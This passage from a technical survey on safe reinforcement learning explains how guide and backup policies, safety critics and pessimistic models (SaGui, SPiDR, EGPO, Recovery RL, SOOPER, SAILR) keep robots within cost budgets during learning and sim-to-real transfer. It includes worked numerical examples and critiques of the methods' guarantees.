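All these policies stay equally cautious after deployment, even if the real floor has excellent grip. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proposes a policy that infers the setting from real data and gradually becomes less cautious. A neural network called an *encoder* turns recent steps into a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarises the setting. The policy takes $z$ as an extra input, so it can learn to brake earlier on a slippery floor than on a dry one.

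The safety critic in this method predicts a distribution of future costs, and the method averages the worst $1-\eta$ fraction of that distribution, where $\eta$ is the risk level. Suppose nine of ten equally likely outcomes cost 5 and the tenth costs 55. With $\eta=0$, the average includes all ten outcomes and equals 10. With $\eta=0.5$, it includes only the worst five and equals 15, and with $\eta=0.9$, it includes only the worst one and equals 55. If this average exceeds the budget, the program adjusts the policy's action in a few small steps to reduce it. Five adjustments took about 3.5 milliseconds in a driving task that required a command every 50 milliseconds.

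The method starts with a high $\eta$, when $z$ is little more than a guess, and lowers it as real data accumulates. The real system stays within the budget, in expectation, if

$$\Delta_c(\eta)\ \ge\ L_c\,\epsilon(N).$$

The left side is the cost that the extra caution saves. On the right, $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in $z$ after $N$ real steps, and $L_c$ is the largest effect that one unit of this error can have. Han and Feng estimate all three quantities in simulation. They assume that the real setting lies within the randomised range, so an effect missing from every simulator is a problem for their method too. They prove only that a suitable $\eta$ exists once $N$ is large enough, so the first steps on the real machine have no guarantee.

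They ran both tests entirely in simulation. In one, a robot drove to goals past hazards, and in the other, an automated car smoothed stop-and-go traffic. The table gives the average cost when test conditions differed from those in training.

| Method | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Driving cost (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Robust training | 24.1 | 27.8 |
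| SPiDR | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 16.8 |

The robust method in this comparison trained against errors in the robot's *observations*, so its poor safety results are weak evidence about methods that plan for the worst dynamics. SPiDR slightly exceeded the safety budget of 10 in navigation, although the budget was within its margin of error. Han and Feng trained across much wider ranges than As and colleagues had used, and suggest that SPiDR's penalty can become too conservative when uncertainty is this large.

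Most of the improvement in navigation seems to have come from inferring the setting. With the encoder but without the adjustable risk level, the average cost was 10.1. Adjusting the risk level made the clearest difference early on, when the version without it exceeded the budget until it had collected enough data.

### From a deployed policy to a guide

Excessive caution is a more serious fault in a guide than in a deployed policy, because a guide shares control with a student. A penalty on disagreement favours standing still, since simulators' predictions seldom differ for a parked car. Han and Feng observed that a robot trained with SPiDR may stop completely to avoid costs. A deployed policy has a task reward to counteract this caution. A SaGui guide is rewarded only for distance, and simulators' predictions probably differ most for the long, fast movements that earn this reward. Engineers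 can add $\lambda v$ to the guide's cost without knowing the task, but they need to check that the guide still explores.

The penalty also teaches the guide to avoid uncertain states, so it gets little practice in them. The student isn't trained to avoid these states and may hand over control there. Like the simulation lemma, SPiDR's bound covers handovers only if training episodes also start in the states where a student might hand over control. Starting some episodes there would also let the guide practice recovering.

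Despite these problems, pessimistic training remains an option for guides. Wendl and colleagues use it to produce the cautious policy that their method, SOOPER, falls back on.

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) adapts SaGui to allow for simulator error. Yang and colleagues had assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety stay the same after the transfer. Zubia and colleagues instead disturb the guide's actions during training, because a disturbed action can have a similar effect to a change in friction or mass. The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary that tries to raise the safety cost. A third version rewards the guide for high entropy. Disturbances probably also suit a guide because, like a student, they push it into states it would not have chosen.

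They prove that if the real dynamics lie in a bounded set, there is a distance $\delta$ such that a guide that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the simulator is also safe in reality. More noise should cover a larger $\delta$, but the exact relationship is known only in special cases. If $\delta$ is large, there may be no safe policy.

Zubia and colleagues measured how much protection the noise gives by testing guides in simulators with 64 combinations of mass and friction, each ranging from half to one and a half times its training value. The table shows the expected cost at the worst combination for three amounts of random noise, where 0.29 means that noise made up 29 per cent of each action.

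| Map | Cost budget | No noise | Noise 0.12 | Noise 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 874 | 3 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 843 | 96 |
| Eight hazards, eight vases | 25 | 537 | 90 | 859 |

No amount of noise worked well on every map, and no guide met the budget at the worst combination on either of the two harder maps. The figures come from a single batch of guides, so they are too unreliable to show which amount of noise is best. They do show that guides trained in the same simulator can differ greatly when the physics changes.

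A guide could be safe itself and still fail to protect its students. On the map with one hazard, the guide with noise of 0.29 stayed within the budget everywhere, but its students had very high costs in some of the harder conditions. Zubia and colleagues argue that a guide that explores more and takes some risks can be more useful to a student than a very conservative one, and can lead to a lower total cost.

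The result was better on the map with five hazards. Students there trained with 1.5 times the original mass and half the friction, which appeared to be the hardest combination. With the noise-trained guide, costs were close to the safe level from the first round of training, and the initial return was much higher than with an ordinary SaGui guide. That guide's own cost at its worst combination was 96, twelve times the budget.

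## Learning the real task under a guide

Once engineers have chosen the real task, SaGui trains a student on the real system and leaves the guide unchanged. The guide chooses some of the actions, and the student earns more reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose. From this point, every unsafe step counts towards the budget.

### A reward for acting like the guide

At each step, the student's reward is

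$$r_t+\beta\,\log\pi_{\text{guide}}\bigl(a_t\mid\Xi(s_t)\bigr).$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $\beta$ is the safety weight, and $\Xi(s_t)$ is the real state without the goal. The less likely the guide is to take an action, the more negative the logarithm and the larger the penalty.

Suppose a robot is next to a hazard, and the guide would turn away with probability 0.5 and cut past the hazard with probability 0.01. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69 and −4.61, a difference of 3.91. Cutting past is worthwhile for the student only if it brings at least $\beta$ times this difference in extra task reward, which is 0.39 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 7.8 when $\beta$ is 2. The safety critic's estimate of future cost counts separately against cutting past.

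Yang and colleagues derive the extra reward from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid\Xi(s))}\right].$$

Subtracting $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward gives the logarithm above plus an entropy bonus. SAC-Lagrangian already rewards entropy, so it can train the student with few changes.

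Because the divergence is averaged over the student's actions rather than the guide's, the student can specialise in whichever of the guide's usual actions lead to the goal. A student that always takes an action to which the guide gives probability 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.69, even though it never takes the guide's other actions. If the guide gave that action probability 0.01, the divergence would be 4.61.

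An action can be safe even if the guide gives it a low probability. The guide learned to cover distance, so it may rarely slow down even where slowing down is safe. A student that has to stop at a precise spot would then be penalized for braking.

$\beta$ rises while the student is over budget and falls once it is under, so the student has a strong incentive to imitate the guide while it is unsafe and can concentrate on the task once it is safe. In their workshop paper, Yang and colleagues argue that the guide's influence vanishes as the student becomes safe, so the method still solves the original problem. But a Lagrange multiplier generally falls to zero only if the best policy has budget to spare. If driving close to hazards saves time, the best safe policy will use the whole budget and $\beta$ will settle above zero. The student will then keep earning reward for imitation and may end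 up with a slower route than the budget allows.

### Two ways to share control

SaGui has two alternative rules for deciding whether the guide or the student acts. The first, *linear decay*, starts with the guide in full control and reduces its share by a fixed amount after every round of training. In some episodes, the program chooses between guide and student at random at every step. In others, it chooses once for the whole episode. Nearly all early episodes use step-by-step choices, while nearly all late ones use a single choice.

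This schedule ignores how safe the student is. Halfway through training, a single policy acts throughout in half the episodes, and that policy is the student in half of those, so the student acts alone in a quarter of all episodes. If its cost return is still 40, these episodes alone add 10 to the average cost, exceeding the budget of 8 on SaGui's semi-dynamic map.

The second rule, *control-switch*, lets the student start every episode. After the first step with a cost, the guide takes over and controls the robot for the rest of the episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the episode's cost return is at most 1 plus the guide's cost after takeover. A budget of 5 is therefore met if the guide's cost after takeover averages at most 4. This holds however bad the student is, although a bad student may leave the robot in states from which the guide does worse.

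Control-switch also adjusts to the student's progress without a schedule. A student with a 1-in-20 chance of an unsafe action at each step will keep control for an average of about 20 steps per episode. If that chance falls to 1 in 2,000, the student will keep control for all 1,000 steps in about 61 per cent of episodes.

The rule is wasteful because the guide never gives control back. If the student brushes a vase at step 20, the guide drives the remaining 980 steps and ignores the goal. Yang and colleagues point out that these steps still have some value, because the guide continues to explore and its data can help the student learn. A recovery policy would only bring the robot back to safety, leaving all the exploring to the student.

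### Why the guide's data can destabilise the student

The student learns from both its own steps and the guide's, but if too many of the steps are the guide's, the student's critics can become badly wrong. A critic estimates the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state, using the action the student would take there. If the guide took a different action in that state, the data don't include the outcome of the student's action, so a wrong estimate can persist and spread to other states.

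Suppose a critic has a single parameter $w$. It estimates the student's action in one state as worth $w$ and its action in the next state as worth $2w$, but both are really worth 0. The guide takes the student's action in the first state and something else in the second. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, each update changes the parameter to

$$w+0.1\,(0.99\times 2w-w)=1.098\,w.$$

After 50 updates, the estimates are more than 100 times their initial size. If the student tried its own action in the second state equally often, the zero reward there would move $w$ towards 0 faster than the other update increased it.

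Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*: a critic that generalises between states, learns from its own estimates, and uses data from a different policy. SaGui reduces the problem by giving each step an *importance weight*, the ratio of the student's probability for the action to that of the policy that chose it:

$$\mathcal{I}(s,a)=\min\left(\max\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)},\,0.1\right),\,2\right),$$

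where $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The program multiplies the step's effect on every update by this weight. If the guide took an action with probability 0.5 and the student would have taken it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. If the student was driving, the weight is 1.

The limits of 0.1 and 2 on the weights prevent a few steps from dominating the training. Without them, an action with a probability of 0.01 under the guide and 0.6 under the student would have a weight of 60. On the static map, where the program trains on batches of 32 steps, that one step could count for more than all the others together. The limits also introduce some bias, because the guide's steps no longer count in exactly the right proportions.

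As a further safeguard, control-switch stores the guide's and the student's steps in separate buffers and draws a training step from the student's buffer with probability 0.75, even if the guide has taken most of the steps.

The weights only change how much each recorded action counts, so they cannot make up for missing data on actions the guide never takes. They also don't correct for the guide visiting different states than the student would. The program calculates each weight when it records the step, so the weight goes out of date as the student changes.

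An experiment on the static map shows that the student needs to control the agent for some of the data collection. When the guide collected all the data, collection was safe, but the student's policy diverged and never became both safe and good at the task.

### EGPO intervenes before the action

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced an earlier method, EGPO, in which a guardian replaces the student's doubtful actions before the car carries them out. The guardian is an expert policy that can already do the student's task. If the expert's probability of choosing the student's proposed action is at least a threshold $\eta$, the car performs that action. Otherwise, the expert chooses the action instead.

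The threshold works because a safe expert seldom takes unsafe actions. If an expert with a small set of possible actions makes an unsafe choice at most 1 per cent of the time, an action that it takes 10 per cent of the time cannot be unsafe. For the general case, Peng and colleagues prove a bound on $\hat V$, the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training:

$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right).$$

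Here $\epsilon$ is the expert's highest probability of an unsafe action in any state, and $K_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that pass the threshold in one state. With $\epsilon=0.001$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.5$ and $K_\eta=1$, the bound is 10.2, compared with at most 0.1 if the expert did all the driving. A higher threshold lowers the bound but lets the student explore less. The proof also assumes the expert is this safe in every state, including those that only a student would reach.

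A student could exploit such a helpful expert by proposing a dangerous action at every step. The expert would then drive all the way to the destination, and the student would collect the reward. EGPO therefore limits the expected number of interventions, using a Lagrange multiplier with the PID update of Stooke and colleagues. A SaGui student has less to gain from doing this because its guide doesn't know where the goal is.

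EGPO also handles the expert's data differently, using conservative Q-learning. In states where the expert intervened, this lowers the critic's estimates for the student's actions and raises them for the expert's, which directly counteracts the kind of runaway overestimate in the example with $w$.

The threshold would probably work less well with a SaGui guide. An expert at the same task will tend to assign a high probability to turning towards the goal, but a guide that doesn't observe the goal may assign this turn as low a probability as one towards a hazard.

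### Measuring the benefit of a guide

Yang and colleagues define four measures of what a student gains from earlier training, compared with a policy that learns from scratch.

- *Safety jump-start* is how much closer to the budget the cost return is in the first episodes.
- *Time to safety* is the number of steps until the cost return is within the budget. The benefit is the difference between the two learners.
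- *Return jump-start* is the difference in return at the beginning.
- *Time to optimum* is the number of steps until the return reaches its best level. Again, the benefit is the difference.

Suppose the cost budget is 5 and a policy learning from scratch starts with a cost return of 60. A guided learner that starts at 20 has a safety jump-start of 40. One that starts at 4 has a jump-start of 55, because a cost return below the budget is counted as 5. If the policy learning from scratch needs 300,000 steps to become safe and the second guided learner is safe from the outset, the difference in time to safety is 300,000 steps.

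Yang and colleagues prioritize the two safety measures and use the other two only to compare methods that never violate the constraint. But both safety measures can miss violations later in training. A policy that starts within the budget and then exceeds it for an hour can still score perfectly on both, so it is important to look at the cost throughout training.

### Results in Safety Gym

The main experiments used the static, semi-dynamic and dynamic maps, with budgets of 5, 8 and 25, and ten runs per method. Of the five comparison methods, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and SAC-Lagrangian learned from scratch, two started from policies that the same algorithms had trained with the distance reward, and one was a modified EGPO.

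| Method | What it starts with | Safe throughout training? | Final policy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and SAC-Lagrangian | Nothing | No | Can be safe on the two easier maps, unsafe on the dynamic map |
| Pre-trained CPO and SAC-Lagrangian | A policy trained for distance | No | Little or no better, except CPO on the static map |
| Modified EGPO | An expert at the real task | Yes | Unsafe |
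| SaGui, linear decay | A guide that cannot see the goal | No | Worse than with control-switch, mainly on the two harder maps |
| SaGui, control-switch | A guide that cannot see the goal | Yes | Safe, with a high return, on all three maps |

These are good results for control-switch, especially since the methods it was compared with had some advantages. The pre-trained policies had learned with the same observations as in the real task, including the goal readings that SaGui removes for its guide. EGPO's expert had already learned the task, so EGPO had a high return from the start. SaGui quickly reached a similar return without an expert trained on the task.

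Pre-training may even have done harm. SAC-Lagrangian adapted particularly badly when it kept its old reward critic. That critic had been trained to predict distance travelled, and had to unlearn this before it could predict progress towards the goal. These results come from only two algorithms in one simulator. Later work on real robots gives more evidence about fine-tuning.

Linear decay failed to keep data collection safe on the two harder maps. Yang and colleagues think students trained with it performed worse because they had too few of their own steps to learn from early in training.

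These results appear as curves, without a table of values, so the exact size of the differences is hard to determine. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), plots the same experiments with a cost axis that reaches 300 on the static map. That is 60 times the budget, so the worst methods probably exceeded the budget by a wide margin.

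"Safe throughout training" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it refers to the average cost over ten runs. A budget of 25 also permits 25 unsafe steps in every episode if costs are not discounted. The workshop paper claims only that SaGui "almost completely prevents" constraint violations, while the conference paper omits the qualification.

The students needed a lot of practice. The curves cover more than 1.2 million steps on the static map and about 4 million on the dynamic one. At the race car's rate of 60 commands a second, that would be nearly 6 hours and more than 18 hours of driving.

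The comparison doesn't show whether SaGui is better than EGPO. Yang and colleagues replaced EGPO's limit on interventions with their own cost budget. Once the student started taking unsafe actions, the expert could take over until the end of the episode. They found that EGPO's final student was unsafe without the expert, and attributed this to the lack of a reward for imitation. But EGPO's limit is meant to make the student independent of the expert, so replacing it may also have contributed.

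### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of SaGui separately on the static map. When the student collected all the data but was still rewarded for imitating the guide, it eventually did about as well as with the full method. But it violated the constraint early in training. This suggests that letting the guide collect some of the data mainly protects the robot while the student is learning, and matters less for the final policy. Imitation alone doesn't protect the robot at the beginning, because the student has to learn to imitate first.

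They also replaced the adaptive weight on imitation, $\beta$, with a fixed weight or with one that decreased on a schedule. Neither change made data collection less safe, but in both cases the student took longer to find a good policy.

The quality of the guide mattered too. With MaxEnt, the guide that had no distance reward, the student's own policy became safe quite slowly and reached a lower return than with the full SaGui guide. All these tests used the easiest map, which had one hazard that never moved, so the parts of the method may matter more or less in other settings.

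Yang later compared guides on two harder tasks. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a goal among eight hazards and a vase. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding the wrong ones, fixed hazards and moving obstacles. The budget was 25 in both, and the students learned with control-switch under three kinds of guide:

- A guide trained to explore as widely as possible, with no cost limit, helped students earn high rewards quickly but did not noticeably improve their safety. Yang turned off the takeover rule for this guide, because an unsafe guide could have made things worse.
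- A guide trained only for random actions within the budget kept the students safe, but they earned less than students with no guide.
- A guide trained to spread its time evenly over the states, within the budget, gave both high rewards and safe training.

The second result is that making a guide safer by making it more timid can hurt the student's performance. A timid guide explores little when it takes over, and the imitation reward encourages the student to be timid too. On the static map, this slowed learning and reduced the student's return. On the harder tasks, a student with no guide got a higher return but was less safe.

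### The same physics on both sides

None of these experiments tested a guide from an inaccurate simulator, because their "real world" is the guide's simulator with a goal added. They are good evidence that a guide can help with a task it wasn't trained on, but no evidence that it works on a floor that differs from the simulated one.

In announcing Safety Gym, OpenAI suggested using the simulator to study safe transfer and changes in conditions. Yang leaves incompatible dynamics to future work and suggests training the guide in a diverse set of environments. Zubia and colleagues later varied the robot's mass and friction, with mixed results.

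A wrong guide could mislead the student through the imitation reward as well as by driving badly. Suppose the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. The guide brakes late with probability 0.5 and early with probability 0.01, but only early braking is safe. Braking early loses the student $3.91\beta$ of imitation reward. It also reduces the safety penalty by $\beta$ times the future cost it avoids. Leaving aside the task reward and entropy, early braking is better only if

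$$\beta\times(\text{future cost avoided})>3.91\,\beta.$$

The $\beta$ cancels, so raising the safety weight doesn't help. The student will learn to brake early only if doing so avoids a future cost of more than 3.91. If late braking leads to a single collision with a cost of 1, the student will keep colliding.

This problem arises because SaGui uses the same weight for safety and for imitation. With separate weights, engineers could reduce imitation if the guide's driving was unsafe on the real floor, and still penalise collisions heavily.

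### The guide takes over too late

With control-switch, the guide takes over only after an unsafe step, so it cannot prevent the first one in an episode. Even a perfect simulator would not remove this limitation.

Suppose a student acting alone would enter a hazard in 40 of 100 episodes and stay there for 50 steps each time. Its average undiscounted cost is 20 per episode. If the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and needs two more to get out, the average falls to 1.2, but 40 episodes still contain an unsafe step. The takeover rule doesn't reduce that number, though the imitation reward may reduce it as the student learns.

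In Safety Gym, the robot can drive out of a hazard and carry on, so it makes sense to limit the time it spends there. A helicopter may crash on its first unsafe step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of robots that work with people and should never injure anyone while exploring, so a guide that takes over after the first injury is no use.

Engineers could make the guide take over sooner by counting a cost whenever the robot comes within a set distance of a hazard. At 4 metres a second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car needs 1.63 metres to stop, so the warning zone would have to be at least that wide. At 8 metres a second, it would need 6.5 metres. A zone wide enough for the faster car would also trigger a takeover whenever a slow car was a few metres from a hazard, even if it was driving away. To avoid this, the switch has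 to depend on the car's direction and speed.

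## Predicting when the guide must take over

A safety critic estimates future cost from the whole state and the action the student proposes, so the switch to the guide can depend on the car's speed and direction. If the program checks this estimate before it sends the command to the motors, the guide can take over before the first collision.

### Safety critics as switches

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed training the critic where failures do little harm, for instance in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot, and keeping it when the robot goes on to learn a new task. Their critic estimates the probability of a future failure, with later failures discounted:

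$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathcal{I}(s)+\bigl(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\bigr)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr].$$

$\mathcal{I}(s)$ is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The program rejects any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold and chooses among the rest. With a threshold of 0.1, it would allow actions with estimates of 0.03 and 0.08 but not one with 0.4.

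The critic's estimate of how dangerous an action is depends on what the robot does afterwards. Early in training, the policy is nearly random, so reckless actions often follow careful ones and make the careful ones look dangerous in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on data from a policy that the critic already restricts. In simulated navigation, walking and in-hand manipulation, their robots had substantially fewer accidents while learning new tasks than robots trained with earlier methods.

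Rejecting actions doesn't help if every available action is risky. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) added a recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate and acts whenever the estimate for the student's proposed action exceeds the threshold. When the recovery policy acts, the program records the student's proposal instead of the recovery action, together with what happened next, so the student learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the student rarely completed its task.

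The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, which engineers can produce by steering the robot toward the nearest obstacle. In a simulated block-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Over three runs on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method.

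In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because a human supervisor could take the recovery policy's place. This result is less encouraging for an automatic guide, which needs a warning early enough to prevent the violation.

A critic trained in a simulator also inherits the simulator's errors. SLowRL avoids this by using a trigger that engineers set by hand. *SEVI* (2026) keeps a learned critic but also calls the recovery policy when the critic's estimate is too uncertain. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the cost of the next few steps. Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER uses a learned model and its uncertainty, and also keeps a running total of the cost.

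### Counting past and future cost

A cost budget covers a whole episode, so the risk a student can afford depends on how much of the budget it has already used. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the student's proposed action and then following the guide. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the student acts. Otherwise, the guide takes over until the end of the episode, as in SaGui's control-switch.

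Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and the discount factor $\gamma^t$ at this step is 0.8. A forecast of 3 gives a total of $2+0.8\times 3=4.4$, so the student acts. A forecast of 4 gives $2+0.8\times 4=5.2$, so the guide takes over. If the cost so far were only 1, a forecast of 4 would give 4.2 and the student could act.

The forecast assumes the guide takes over immediately after the proposed action, so it doesn't depend on what the student would do later. Recovery RL's critic instead estimates the risk for the student and the recovery policy together, and that risk changes as the student learns. *RECREG* (2026) also trains a separate backup policy and uses it to determine which situations are safe.

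Discounting weakens the rule late in an episode. With $\gamma=0.99$, a predicted cost of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards would add only 0.66 to the total, so a student that had used 2 of its 5 points could keep control despite this prediction. The experiments are more reassuring than the formula because Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs in them.

### How real data tighten the forecast

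The real dynamics are unknown, so the program learns a model of them from the real drives. The model is an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state. After $n$ episodes, the average of their predictions is $\mu_n$, and the spread, $\sigma_n$, measures the model's uncertainty.

Ideally, the forecast would be the highest cost under any model that is plausible given the data. Finding that model is intractable, so SOOPER follows the average prediction and adds a pessimism penalty:

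$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(c_k+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\right].$$

The sum starts with the student's action $a$ in state $s$, and the guide chooses every later action. SPiDR, which Wendl and colleagues use to train guides for their simulated tests, also penalises disagreement, but between simulators, and that disagreement stays the same as the real car collects data. SOOPER's networks learn from real data, so their disagreement tends to shrink.

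In the worked example, the forecast of 4 might consist of 1 for expected collisions and 3 for uncertainty. If a few more drives reduce the uncertainty by a third, the forecast falls to 3. The student may now take the action that the program had blocked, although neither the car nor the guide has changed.

Wendl and colleagues prove that this forecast is an upper bound on the true cost if $\lambda$ is large enough, but the value given by the proof can be impractically large. For example, with a four-component state, random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01, $\gamma=0.99$, and the proof's other constants set to 1, $\lambda$ is 29,700. An uncertainty of only 0.00001 at every step then adds almost 30 to the forecast. In experiments, $\lambda$ is tuned. On a cart-pole swing-up task, larger values kept the cost within the budget more consistently without much loss of performance.

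### Imagined episodes and exploration bonuses

The student trains in the learned model, where it can try dangerous manoeuvres without damaging anything. An imagined episode ends when the student proposes an action that would make the program call the guide on the real car. The student then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the guide would have earned from there. Ending episodes this way replaces a cost budget.

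Unlike a SaGui guide, SOOPER's guide has already learned the task in the simulator, so it can earn a reward. Suppose the guide would earn 4 by taking a wide route around the tyres. A student that triggers a takeover gets 4, but it might get 6 by finding a faster route within the budget. An ordinary learning algorithm will favour the faster route, so SOOPER doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. If the student can't find anything better than the guide's route, it loses little by letting the guide drive.

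When Wendl and colleagues let imagined episodes continue past the point where the guide takes over, costs stayed high on the pole and race-car tasks because the student had no signal that it was triggering the guide. When they ended the episodes at that point, the student needed the guide less and less often.

Pessimism has a drawback, though. The program may forbid a good route only because the car has never driven near it. SOOPER therefore rewards the student for visiting uncertain places, with the bonus

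$$(\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert.$$

Suppose the fastest route runs between two tyres, and $\Phi_t$ would reach 6 there, mostly because of uncertainty. With a budget of 5, the student can't enter the gap, but the bonus encourages it to drive nearby, where $\Phi_t$ stays below 5. Data from these nearby drives improve the model's predictions for the gap. Once $\Phi_t$ for the gap falls below 5, the student can drive through.

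The same uncertainty raises both the reward and the forecast cost, but the two effects don't cancel, because the bonus changes which actions the student proposes, and the car still carries them out only if they pass the safety test.

Several earlier methods first explored without a task reward to widen the set of safe policies, then learned the task. SOOPER does both at once. On the pole task, an intermediate bonus worked best because the student explored too little with a small bonus and too much with a large one.

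### The two theorems

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Random disturbances are Gaussian and have the same variance everywhere.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change gradually between nearby states and actions, at rates with known limits.
- The dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data. Formally, they belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a standard class of smooth functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
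- The model is calibrated: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real dynamics stay within its margins of error for every state, action and episode.
- The guide meets the budget under every model in a starting set $\mathcal{F}_0$, which includes the real system. Its real future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy from any state.

The most important requirement is that the guide is safe under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, because the student can take risks only if the guide can rescue it.

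The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the behaviour policy meets the budget in every episode, including the first:

$$J_C(\bar\pi_n)\le d\qquad\text{for } n=1,\dots,N.$$

The proof works step by step. At the start, the guide can control the whole episode within the budget. The student may take each action only if the guide could take over afterwards and still be expected to finish within the budget. If the guide never takes over, the accumulated cost stays below $d$ throughout the episode.

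This argument appears to have a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5, there is no discounting, and an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, where the guide's future cost is 8 or 1.8. The average is 4.9, so the student may take the action. After the bad outcome, the guide takes over and the cost is 8. After the good outcome, the student still has budget left and can use almost all of it, for a cost of about 4.9. The average cost is then about 6.5, which exceeds the budget. The proof does not account for the guide taking over mainly after bad outcomes, while the student can use up the remaining budget after good ones.

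The excess is at most how far one unlucky step raises the expected cost above the forecast. With 60 commands a second, one step usually changes little, and the pessimism penalty adds some margin. Returning control to the student once the danger has passed, as Recovery RL and *SEVI* do, would give it more chances to use such savings.

The second theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between the best safe policy's return and the car's actual return. Over $N$ episodes, total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{N}$ multiplied by $\Gamma^{7/2}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret. The bound on average regret approaches zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. The theorem also assumes that the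 best policy leaves some of its budget unused. It improves on some earlier guarantees by counting losses during learning, not just the quality of the final policy.

If the guide is less safe than the best policy in some states, SOOPER may never reach the best policy. For example, the best policy might drive safely between two tyres where the guide would hit one. SOOPER won't let the student enter the gap, however much data it has. It instead converges to the best policy among those from which the guide can safely take over.

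### If the real system lies outside the starting set

Engineers with a simulator can define the starting set by a maximum error $u(s,a)$ for each state and action:

$$\mathcal{F}_0=\bigl\{\tilde f:\ |\tilde f(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)|\le u(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a\bigr\},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the simulator's prediction. The set can cover effects that the simulator omits, as long as $u$ is large enough. But nobody can determine $u$ from the simulator alone.

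Suppose the simulator predicts that hard braking reduces the car's speed by 0.13 metres a second in each step of a sixtieth of a second, and engineers allow for an error of 0.03. The weakest braking in the set of models is then 0.10 per step, which stops a car travelling at 4 metres a second in 1.33 metres. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the speed falls by only 0.08 per step, and the car needs 1.63 metres. A guide that starts braking 1.4 metres from a tyre would therefore stop in time under every model in the set, but the car would hit the tyre on the real floor.

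Neither theorem applies in this case. The forecast may be too low, so the program may hand control to the guide too late. Even if the guide is in control from the start, it may exceed the budget, and the rule offers no safer alternative.

In the theory, more data cannot correct the mistake. Each set of plausible models contains only models from the earlier sets, so a system missing from $\mathcal{F}_0$ can never be added later. The neural networks in the practical version are more flexible and may learn how the real car brakes. This would improve the timing of takeovers, but the car might hit tyres before then, and the guide would still brake as it did in the simulator.

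### SAILR compares the student with the guide

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) introduced SAILR, SOOPER's main rival, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. SAILR calls a backup policy $\mu$ when the student's proposal is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

Here $Q$ estimates the discounted probability of failure if the backup takes over after the action.

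Suppose a car is already sliding towards a wall. It would crash with probability 0.60 under the backup and 0.58 under the student's action. A rule that forbids any risk above 0.2 would call the backup, which is slightly worse. SAILR compares the two risks and lets the student act, and the student may discover a way out. In a safe place, where the backup's risk is 0.01 and the student's is 0.15, SAILR with $\eta = 0.05$ intervenes because the difference exceeds $\eta$, while the rule with a fixed limit of 0.2 would not. SOOPER doesn't compare the two risks, so it can hand control to a guide that is no safer than the student.

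Small extra risks can add up. If the estimates of $Q$ are exact, the probability of failure exceeds the backup's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 0.1 for $\eta=0.001$, but for $\eta=0.01$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing. Even with $\eta=0$, an error of up to 0.001 in every estimate can add about 0.2 to the bound, which is a serious concern for a critic trained in a simulator.

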